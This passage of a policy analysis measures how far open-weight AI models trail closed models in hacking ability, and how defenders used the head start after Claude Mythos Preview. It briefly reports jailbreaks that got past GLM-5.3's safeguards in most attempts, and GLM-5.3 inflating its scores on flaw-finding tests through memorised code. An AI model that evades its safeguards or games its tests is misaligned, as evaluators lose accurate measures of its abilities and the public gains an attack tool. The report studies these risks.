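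AISI first gave the models 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw, taking apart a compiled program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, eight called for an expert with ten years or more, and the rest fell in between. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. AISI judged DeepSeek V4-Pro comparable to Opus 4.5, which had come out five months before it. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, places DeepSeek V4-Pro somewhere between Opus 4.5 and the older GPT-5, so the gap may be longer than five months.

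The second test, "The Last Ones", was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when it was new. The headline range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro.

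The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus, but the extra attempts would help little if the model always got stuck at the same step.

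AISI lists several limits. The simulated network had no defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. There were few such networks, so AISI gives this comparison less weight than the narrow tasks. It could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' best performance, so the results may slightly understate their ability.

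American testers at CAISI reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2. They judged it about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, a lag of just over four months, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a lag of about six months.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test the two governments published in late July, does not give the lag in months. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones", compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. When asked to build exploits for 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome. The best models did so for 20 flaws on average.

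Epoch AI has a separate index for hacking, which it says combines about fifteen tests that mostly measure how well a model can build exploits. In October 2026, Barry used the index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* to compare Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, with earlier closed models. Exploit building was Kimi K3's weak point, so an index based mainly on that skill might well show a longer lag than AISI's broader set of narrow tasks.

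| Published by | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, 2023–2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | Just over 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on narrow hacking tasks | 4 months |
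| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on a long simulated attack | Almost 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The available measurements don't show whether hacking ability spreads more slowly than general ability. Epoch's figures suggest that it does, but CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, and Epoch's stricter rule would remove most of the difference in Epoch's figures.

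### How to read a lag

A lag helps estimate a containment window only if it compares the dates when models reached the same level of capability. Epoch also reports that open-weight models were eight points behind on average in early 2026, but a gap in points measures how much better the leader is on a given day. To estimate how long they have, defenders need to choose one capability, find the first closed model that had it, and count the days until an open-weight model has it too.

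The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. GLM-5.2 came out 131 days after Opus 4.6, the closed model it matched. If no better open-weight model had appeared by 26 July, the day before Moonshot's deadline for publishing Kimi K3's weights, the lag would have grown to 171 days. Lags measured on release day are therefore shorter than the average over time.

A developer's lag on narrow tasks can also be a poor guide to its lag on long attacks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without help. But the security company Irregular found that it completed only three of 13 multi-stage attacks even once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Containment may therefore end months earlier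 for attackers who only want help with exploits than for those who want a model to carry out a long attack.

Averages can also understate the danger. Kimi K3 usually got stuck about halfway through "The Last Ones", but it finished in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. One success is weak evidence for that rate, and a real company might notice the failed attempts. Still, an attacker with many poorly defended targets doesn't need a reliable model.

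All these lags show how long it took to catch up in the past. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. A large jump might take longer to match than a small one, or it might take less time once everyone knows it is possible.

Published lags also leave out models that a company hasn't released, because they compare public releases. Epoch acknowledges that leading laboratories don't always release their best models and that its index misses the unreleased ones. Its data list one such system, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician from May 2026, without a score.

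Published lags are counted from a model's release, so they leave out any time the developer had the model before then. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before the announcement, so a published lag of seven months would really be nearly eight and a half. Outside defenders can't use the extra weeks unless the developer tells them what is coming.

Containment can also end without the public knowing. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, but its staff must have had the model earlier, and a government with influence over the company could have used it then.

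## The head start for defenders after Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to the defenders in Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything that could build complete exploits without human help. On 28 August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which can do much of the same work. The head start lasted 143 days from the announcement, or 185 days from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview.

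Anthropic stated in advance what the head start after Claude Mythos Preview was for, so we can check how much of that work got done. Nobody had planned how to use the months between the Liberator and a practical printed gun.

### From April to August

*Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview at the start. A small group from an online forum also gained access on the first day, so containment was never complete.

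By 30 April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level. It was also a closed model, so this did not make the capability available to everyone, but Anthropic could no longer decide alone how long defenders' head start would last.

In June the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models. Days later, on 16 June, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model about as good at hacking as a Claude model from February. The US order did not affect GLM-5.2, which anyone could download. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that officials were still debating how to release Anthropic's next models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that month that the United States led China by six to nine months.

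Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. As far as is known, the defenders' head start ended without anyone stealing Anthropic's weights.

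| Model | Weights published | Days after 7 April | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 70 | 21.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July (planned) | 111 | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | 28 August | 143 | 54.4 |
| Mythos Preview | Not published | | 57.2 |

CAISI measured Kimi K3's score on this exploit-building test and Z.ai reported GLM-5.3's, so small differences between the two scores mean little. Still, most of the progress came in the last month. If open-weight models had kept improving at the pace of the six weeks between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, they would not have reached GLM-5.3's score until late October.

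One could also argue that the head start ended in June. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most criminal hacking doesn't depend on any single difficult task, so a gang gains more from an agent that helps with many ordinary tasks and that it can run privately, with no company watching. If that capability is what matters, defenders had 70 days. For building difficult exploits, 143 days is the better figure, provided GLM-5.3 really matched Mythos Preview.

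### How close the match was

Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on building exploits. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). If the two models were equally good, a gap of six or more successes would occur by chance more than half the time. The results are compatible with anything from GLM-5.3 being slightly better to Mythos Preview succeeding 1.6 times as often. The uncertainty is larger if the models made repeated attempts at the same flaws, because such attempts are not independent.

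CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September. According to AsiaOne, it found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, about four months behind the leading US systems. Four months before the release of the weights was late April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were the leaders, so this estimate agrees well with Anthropic's result. Barry's estimate of six to seven months would put GLM-5.3 level with weaker closed models, from around February.

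GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April model, but still trailed its successor, Mythos 5, at exploiting flaws. In Z.ai's comparison, GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 were level at finding flaws, but GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Z.ai also reported that GLM-5.3 completed 130 exploit tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. The company conceded that its model was better at finding and verifying flaws than at exploiting them, KrASIA reported.

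Irregular based its 13 multi-stage attacks partly on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 completed three of them: it broke into one application, used that to reach internal services, and wrote and repaired its own scripts. The model never refused. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, but the tests were not identical, and GPT-6 Astra is a much later model than Mythos Preview. Irregular's result therefore doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview at long attacks.

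Irregular also found that memorisation can inflate scores on tests of how well models find software flaws. Researchers had planted flaws in open-source code, and GLM-5.3 often remembered the original version. Memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the clean code can spot a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but it can't find a flaw that was always in the code this way. Closed models also do this, so the tests may still rank models correctly even if the scores are too high.

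Anthropic has a commercial interest here because it sells access to closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap rival that customers can run themselves. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude. The comparison is flattering to Anthropic, and it matters less than it seems to, because people who hold a model's weights can remove its safeguards anyway.

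The exploit results deserve more trust. A company gains little by announcing that a free model nearly equals the one it restricts, and two government bodies, CAISI and Japan's AI safety institute, found much the same. The Japanese institute concluded on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing exploits as GLM-5.2, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

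The match with Claude Mythos Preview in exploit building was close enough to end the defenders' head start on 28 August. Anyone who wanted a model to carry out a whole break-in unaided probably still had to wait.

### Z.ai's case for release

Z.ai presented the release as a gain for defenders. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," the company wrote, in a post that Axios quoted. "It must also have an open shield."

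Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tested it with two Chinese universities and several security firms, and they found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) notes that open-weight models often cost much less to run than closed ones, so more companies can afford to check their own software.

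Z.ai's best example was Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 break-in. Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 because safeguards on American models stopped those models from helping. An investigator has to examine attack code, which can trigger the same safeguards as a criminal's request. But GLM-5.2 was already public and good enough for that job, so the example supports open-weight models in general more than it supports publishing a stronger one that month.

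Z.ai has its own commercial interest. Its shares rose more than 2,000% between its January listing and late June, as GLM-5.2 drew attention.

The two-week delay had no clear benefit. Selected partners had time to scan some software, but even Mozilla had recently needed a median of 19 days to ship a finished security fix. The delay was also meant to strengthen the model's safeguards, but Anthropic's testers then got past them easily. Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control of the model once the weights were public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, still make organisations register before using their most capable hacking models.

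Few people can run GLM-5.3 at home. Reports put its size at either 320 billion or 700 billion parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights alone would fill four processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or nine at the larger size. But Z.ai's licence lets hosting companies offer the model to their own customers, and the hosts that Epoch AI used did not block its attacks on Firefox.

### From a finding to an installed fix

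By early June the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws, but finding a flaw is only the first step in protecting users. Someone has to check that the flaw is real and hasn't already been reported. A report then goes to the people who maintain the software, who in open-source projects are often volunteers. They have to reproduce the problem, write a fix that breaks nothing else and publish a new version. Any companies that have built the software into their products must then update those products, and users have to install the update.

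Large companies that control their own code got through these steps fastest. Mozilla reported that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. Firefox updates itself on most computers, so those fixes reached users within days or weeks. Epoch AI's later attacks showed that the browser still wasn't safe. Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), though "issues" may include much more than software flaws.

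Progress was far slower in open-source software, the only part of Glasswing that outsiders can follow. Anthropic publishes a dashboard of totals and a ledger of individual findings. The figures below show both as of 2 November.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
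| Fix published by the project | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 217 |
| Fix installed by users | Unknown |

The first delay was in checking the candidate vulnerabilities. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that the outside firms had checked 5,008 candidates by 26 August, two days before GLM-5.3's weights came out. They checked another 1,368 by 2 November, while Anthropic's models added nearly 12,000 new candidates. At that pace, the firms would need more than four years to clear the backlog, even if the models found nothing else. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step", and says it has confirmed flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report.

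Maintainers were the second source of delay. The security company VulnCheck, the harshest critic of Glasswing's record, counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's dashboard and found that VulnCheck had undercounted the fixes. The dashboard's total of 629 includes every flaw for which a project has published a fix, even if the maintainers never answered Anthropic's report.

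The higher figure is better here because a fix protects users even if nobody updates the ledger, but it is still only about 12% of the flaws reported. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and advertises its products at the end of its article, which may explain the tone but doesn't make its numbers wrong.

Some of the shortfall is a matter of time. In early September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted about 2,300 reports received by maintainers, apparently using data from 26 August. More than half of the reports in the November total were therefore less than ten weeks old. But the same count is the nearest thing to a record of the ledger when the window closed, and it lists only 202 of 26,153 possible flaws as fixed.

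Maintainers complained about the quality of the reports as well as the number. Daniel Stenberg runs curl, a data-transfer program built into many devices. In May he described spending hours on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos Preview, only one of which was a real flaw, and a minor one. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 later reports, rated six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine. Experts have searched curl for flaws for many years, so an average project probably has more left to find.

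The severity ratings were also a problem. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A maintainer with little time can't use such ratings to decide which report to open first.

This may not be inevitable. Cornelißen runs a much smaller scanning service that checks each finding and supplies a reproducible demonstration before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and the maintainers have fixed 80% of them. These figures come from Cornelißen himself, and checking every finding limits how many the service can report. But they suggest that maintainers fix flaws at a reasonable rate when someone else has already checked the findings.

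In the ledger, Anthropic had marked two findings as duplicates in September and 1,670 in November, more than a fifth of the entries made public. The jump looks more like Anthropic catching up on its records than a sudden rise in other people finding the same flaws, and some duplicates may be repeats among Anthropic's own findings. But VulnCheck had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely it is that someone else will find the flaw first. If that happened here, attackers could have found some of the waiting flaws too.

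These figures exclude the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found in their own products and fixed without mentioning Glasswing. Those fixes could easily account for most of what defenders gained from the 143 days. From the public record, the time seems to have helped companies with their own security staff a good deal but done little for volunteer projects.

### Who had to wait

Most defenders had no access to Mythos Preview during this head start. The first partners were mainly large technology companies. Anthropic added more partners in June, but the maintainers of small projects mostly depended on Anthropic to scan their code and send them the results.

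Anthropic widened access on 8 October, 41 days after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, by opening a free scanner to open-source projects that asked for it. The scanner's reports include proposed fixes, and projects can choose to receive them without waiting for human review (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). Nearly 5,000 reports went out unreviewed, which shortened the queue for review but left more work for the projects. Also in October, Anthropic merged Glasswing and another access programme into one three-tier scheme (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

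One security researcher outside the programme told Axios in June that he used the leading models to understand which attacks were coming, and worried that restrictions would leave defenders with fewer ways to do this. The June order made this problem worse for foreigners, who run much of the same software as Americans and face the same criminals.

Wider access may not have changed much. Axios noted that researchers could already find many of the same flaws by other means, and the security firm Aisle claimed that its own AI agents had beaten Mythos Preview in several tests. More people finding flaws would also have lengthened the queues of flaws waiting to be fixed. A small hospital had little use for a model that finds flaws in Windows, because it needed Microsoft to fix them and somebody to install the updates.

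Maintainers are the group for whom earlier access would probably have made a real difference, if it came with help. They know their own code and can often dismiss in minutes a false report that would take an outside reviewer hours. If the October scanner had opened in April, maintainers who wanted it would have had nearly five months to work through its reports before GLM-5.3 came out. But every additional user would have made a leak more likely, and Anthropic had already lost control of some access on the first day.

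From January 2027, Anthropic plans to give maintainers 30 days before it discloses serious flaws. The deadline may make some maintainers act faster, but it could also expose the users of any project that can't meet it.

### More recorded flaws, and the attacks so far

In April, Chmura (2026) predicted in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that attackers would make more use of known flaws that users had not yet patched. The number of known flaws has grown. By early November, VulnCheck had counted 93,450 entries published in 2026 in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) put the total above 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the figure for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

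Most of these flaws were already in the software, and recording them is the first step towards fixing them. But attackers also learn where to look when the flaws are published, and a company that used to review a few hundred relevant entries a year may now have to review twice as many with the same staff.

The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so when the number of recorded flaws doubles, the number exploited doubles too. If that share holds for all of the first 100,000 flaws recorded in 2026, attackers will have exploited about 1,400 of them, compared with fewer than 700 from the year before. The number for 2026 may also rise, since attackers have had little time to exploit the most recent entries.

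VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic. At an exploitation rate of 1.4%, one would expect about six. VulnCheck takes the low number as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. That inference is weak, because defenders found these flaws first and often fixed them before publication, so attackers should have had less use for them. One would hope to see a low number if Glasswing worked, but one would also see it if the flaws had never been worth attacking.

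No serious attack had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, 39 days after its release, according to Blanco's summary of an argument by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. The lack of attributed attacks does count against the most alarming predictions, that criminals would cause obvious havoc within weeks.

But 39 days is a short time. Break-ins through phf didn't rise sharply until six months after its publication. A criminal who runs GLM-5.3 on rented processors also leaves no record with Z.ai, and investigators who recover an exploit usually can't tell which model wrote it. Some attackers are already using other open tools. In August, before Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights, Axios reported that the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

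## Signals that a window is closing

After Claude Mythos Preview, defenders had several signs that their head start was ending, from OpenAI matching the model in April to Z.ai announcing GLM-5.3 in August. Other windows have closed with much less notice.

Eight kinds of event could plausibly warn that a capability is about to spread. One is public proof that the capability is possible, which shows rivals that it is worth trying. Another is a second group reproducing the result independently, after which the original holders can no longer contain it alone. A third is a rival nearly matching the leader in tests, because that rival will probably catch up if it keeps improving.

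More people can acquire a capability when its price falls, or when it no longer depends on a chokepoint, such as a material or machine they couldn't get at any price. Volunteers in an online community can improve a technique, and one of them may build a tool for unskilled users. The first use by a non-expert shows that the capability can be used without the original skill.

### The signals in past cases

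| Signal | Case | Date of signal | Ready use by outsiders | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public proof | phf web server flaw | 5 February 1996 | June 1996 | 4 months |
| Public proof | Printed guns | 5 May 2013 | 2020 | Just under 7 years |
| Public proof | LLaMA | 24 February 2023 | 4 March 2023 | 8 days |
| Public proof | Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 28 August 2026 | 143 days |
| Independent reproduction | Airborne H5N1 | 2011 | None known | Over 14 years so far |
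| Independent reproduction | GPT-2 | Early June 2019 | 22 August 2019 | About 11 weeks |
| Independent reproduction | GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview | 30 April 2026 | 28 August 2026 | 120 days |
| Falling price | Finding flaws with AI | July 2026 | 28 August 2026 | 4–8 weeks, in hindsight |
| Online community | Face-swapping | 2 November 2017 | January 2018 | 9–11 weeks |
| Near-match in tests | GLM-5.2, at finding flaws | 25 June 2026 | 28 August 2026 | 64 days |
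| Near-match in tests | GLM-5.3, at building exploits | 14 August 2026 | 28 August 2026 | 14 days |
| Loss of a chokepoint | Horsepox made from ordered DNA | 2018 | None known | 8 years so far |
| Loss of a chokepoint | FGC-9, which needs no regulated gun parts | 2020 | 2020 | None |
| Tool for unskilled users | phf script | June 1996 | June 1996 | None |
| Tool for unskilled users | FakeApp | January 2018 | January 2018 | None |
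| First use by a non-expert | Printed gun parts in the Halle attack | October 2019 | 2020 | Up to 7 months |
| First use by a non-expert | phf break-ins | By August 1996 | June 1996 | None |

Public proof of a capability gave between eight days and almost seven years of warning. Outsiders needed only a file to use LLaMA, while people who wanted a practical printed gun had to wait for better designs and cheaper printers. Public proof is therefore a good reason to start preparing, but a poor guide to how much time is left.

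Independent reproduction gave useful warning in both AI cases, but what it shows depends on who reproduced the capability. When a student announced that he had copied GPT-2, it was clear that many others could too. The two laboratories that made airborne H5N1 had the same rare skills, so their success was no evidence that amateurs could do the same.

A near-match on a test is evidence only about the ability tested. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that in June 2026 two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. The model was still far behind Mythos Preview at building exploits. A defender who took the June results as a sign that exploit building would follow had about two months to act.

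Few people outside Reddit knew about the face-swapping forum until Motherboard's article appeared, only three to five weeks before FakeApp came out. To use this kind of signal, someone has to watch obscure forums and be able to tell a serious project from a passing craze.

The price of finding a software flaw with AI can fall very fast. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a test of seven publicly available AI models on a critical flaw in Chrome's engine that was not in their training data. Finding the flaw was out of reach in May 2026, cost $43 in July and cost about $4 in September. This is one flaw, chosen by a company that sells AI-run security testing, so the usual fall may be slower. Defenders also could not have made this comparison in July, because it includes September's price.

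The window usually closed when a tool for unskilled users appeared. Such tools still have some use as signals, because the harm often comes later. After the phf script and the EternalBlue leak, it was too late to contain the capability, but defenders still had weeks to install a patch.

Whether a warning is early enough depends on how long the response takes. A website's owner can take it offline in minutes, but *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that most of the safety practices it recommends to AI developers need more than two years of preparation. Apart from the biology cases, where the window may still be open, only the first printed gun was preceded by that much warning.

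### Exploit prices

The price of an exploit should fall when more people can build one, which could give early warning, but it is hard to find out what anyone pays. The researcher Max Smeets told Tech Monitor that brokers' published price lists are a poor guide to actual payments. Documents leaked in 2015 from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, showed that it had trouble both buying and selling zero-days. Researchers were apparently paid in instalments, which could stop if the exploit turned up in use elsewhere. A record of cancelled instalments would be a much better signal than a price list, but brokers have no reason to publish one.

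Criminal forums are easier to observe. According to Trend Micro's *The Rise and Imminent Fall of the N-Day Exploit Market*, a zero-day on these forums typically costs more than $5,000 and loses most of its value once a patch exists. The price drop gives defenders no advance notice because they can already see the patch.

For *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017), Allodi spent about six months gaining admission to a Russian criminal market and studied its trade in exploits from 2010 to 2017. Of 78 exploits that had been on sale for at least a year, 66 appeared in the security company Symantec's records of large-scale attacks. In his statistical model, doubling the replies to an advertisement roughly doubled the odds that the exploit would appear in those records, and doubling the price roughly halved those odds.

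This is good evidence that cheap, much-discussed exploits get used more, but weaker evidence that price or discussion gives warning. Allodi seems to have counted replies over the whole life of each advertisement, so some may have come after the attacks began. Only 12 of the exploits never appeared in the records, a small comparison group. The market also sold exploits for flaws that were already public, and half of the new exploits went on sale more than three months after the flaw's disclosure.

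AI may make prices even harder to interpret. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026), who heads an exploit research firm, uses "half-day" for an exploit whose flaw is still secret but lies in software that AI models search heavily. A buyer has to assume that somebody will soon find and fix the flaw, so the price could fall even if nobody else can build such an exploit yet. She also expects the market to swing quickly between shortage and glut. She has no price data to support this forecast.

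### Prediction scores and lists of exploited flaws

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will use a published flaw within the next 30 days, to help companies decide what to patch first. It learns from recorded attacks, public exploit code, social media and many other sources.

EPSS predicts well which flaws attackers will use, at least by its developers' own figures. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares it with the common rule of fixing every flaw with a severity of 7 or more out of 10. That rule covers about 75% of the flaws that attackers use in the following month, but it requires a company to fix 51% of all flaws, and attackers use only about 6% of those. With EPSS, a company can get the same coverage by fixing 6% of all flaws, and attackers use 47% of those.

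The US cybersecurity agency keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used or tried to use. In *Efficacy of EPSS in High Severity CVEs found in CISA KEV*, Parla (2024) checked whether EPSS gave early warning of 250 flaws listed between March 2023 and July 2024 by looking up each flaw's score just before it was listed. More than two-thirds had scores below 36%, the level above which a published strategy for using EPSS recommends fixing a flaw first.

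A later comparison, *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late* (Netzer, 2026), found much the same. For 22 flaws listed between October 2025 and March 2026, the median change in score was 121 times larger after listing than before, and all 22 scores jumped two days after listing. Netzer works for a company that sells a competing service, and a ratio like this becomes very large when the earlier change is close to zero. EPSS also uses the catalogue as an input, so part of the jump comes from the listing itself.

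These results are compatible with the developers' figures. EPSS recorded attacks on about 12,000 flaws every month in early 2025, and many of those attacks must have been on flaws that criminals had used for years. A system can perform well overall by recognising these while still missing the first attacks on a new one. Parla found this difference among the most severe flaws. All but two of those from 2022 or earlier had high scores before listing, whereas 42 of the 57 newer ones had consistently low scores.

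The score also depends heavily on whether an attack is available in a ready-made tool. An earlier version of EPSS lowered its score for a notorious flaw in the widely used software Log4j by more than 30 points when someone removed an attack on it from the free toolkit Metasploit. The score recovered when the attack returned about 25 days later. People had posted many versions of the exploit on GitHub in the meantime, so the danger changed much less than the score.

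EPSS V5 came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports an accuracy of 0.633, up from 0.514, on a scale where random guessing would score about 0.025 and perfection 1. That figure measures how well the system ranks flaws, not how far in advance it warns about new ones, and nobody seems to have repeated Parla's test on the new version.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA adds flaws to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue only after attackers have used them, sometimes years later. Attackers widely exploited a flaw in Apache Flink, a data-processing program, between November 2020 and January 2021, but CISA did not list it until May 2024. Still, a listing can come before most of the harm. CISA listed Citrix Bleed on 18 October 2023, six days before a detailed public explanation of the flaw and 13 days before a ready-made attack for Metasploit, a free hacking tool.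 The listing gave useful warning to companies that only unskilled attackers would target.

### Downloads, forks and government tests

Download counts are easy to collect but can overstate or understate how far a capability has spread. The Liberator's 100,000 downloads came years before printed guns were practical, while LLaMA spread by torrent and private copying, which no single site could count. On code-sharing sites, people can also count forks, which are copies that other users can modify. Most forks never change, so the number of people contributing working improvements is probably a better signal. Nobody appears to have tested how well any of these counts predicts the spread of a dangerous capability.

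Government tests have a better record, though a short one. They can confirm that a developer's public proof is real, as when AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. They also provide estimates of how long rivals take to catch up. In July 2026, AISI put open-weight models four to seven months behind on hacking. Counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview, that lag would put an open-weight match between 7 August and 7 November. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August.

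AISI had warned against using its estimate this way, and one success doesn't prove the warning wrong. Its 2025 estimate of six to ten months would have pointed to October at the earliest. The test of Kimi K3 could also have falsely reassured defenders. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI reported that it was "significantly below" the best models, but a much stronger open-weight model was available 36 days later. Testing the best model available today can't measure one that another company is about to finish.

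The timing of tests also matters, because a rough result before release is more useful for early warning than a precise one afterwards. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model became available to download. The American assessment of GLM-5.3 came 20 days after the weights were released, and 日本時事新聞 reported a Japanese one that came 63 days after. The Kimi K3 test was published four days before the weights were due to be released, which was possible because the model was already available as a service. The test was quick, and its overall estimate of the model's hacking ability was based on a single set of 41 tasks.

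### False alarms

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in February 2019 because it was worried about fake news, impersonation and spam. The press called the model too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity.

People who raised the alarm about GPT-2 were right that the capability would spread, and others reproduced the model within months. But OpenAI found no strong evidence of the misuse they feared, probably because the model wasn't good enough to make much difference to a spammer or propagandist. Evidence that a capability is spreading is therefore not enough to show that it is dangerous.

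Withholding the full GPT-2 model did little direct harm, because outside researchers could study smaller versions while they waited. The damage to credibility may have been greater, since people who remember GPT-2 have a reason to take the next company that withholds a model less seriously. One could reply that a cautious policy will always produce some false alarms, and that this one let OpenAI practice when little was at stake.

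How often the signals in the table give false alarms is unknown, since most of the cases are famous because the capability spread. Measuring the rate would require collecting every public demonstration, near-match and busy forum, including the many that were not followed by spread. EPSS is unusual in having such a figure. At the setting its developers describe, 53% of the flaws it picks out have no recorded attack in the next month. Companies still find it useful, because applying an unnecessary patch takes little effort.

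Some alarms also look false because people responded to them, which may be true of PHP2Shell.

### The Collingridge dilemma

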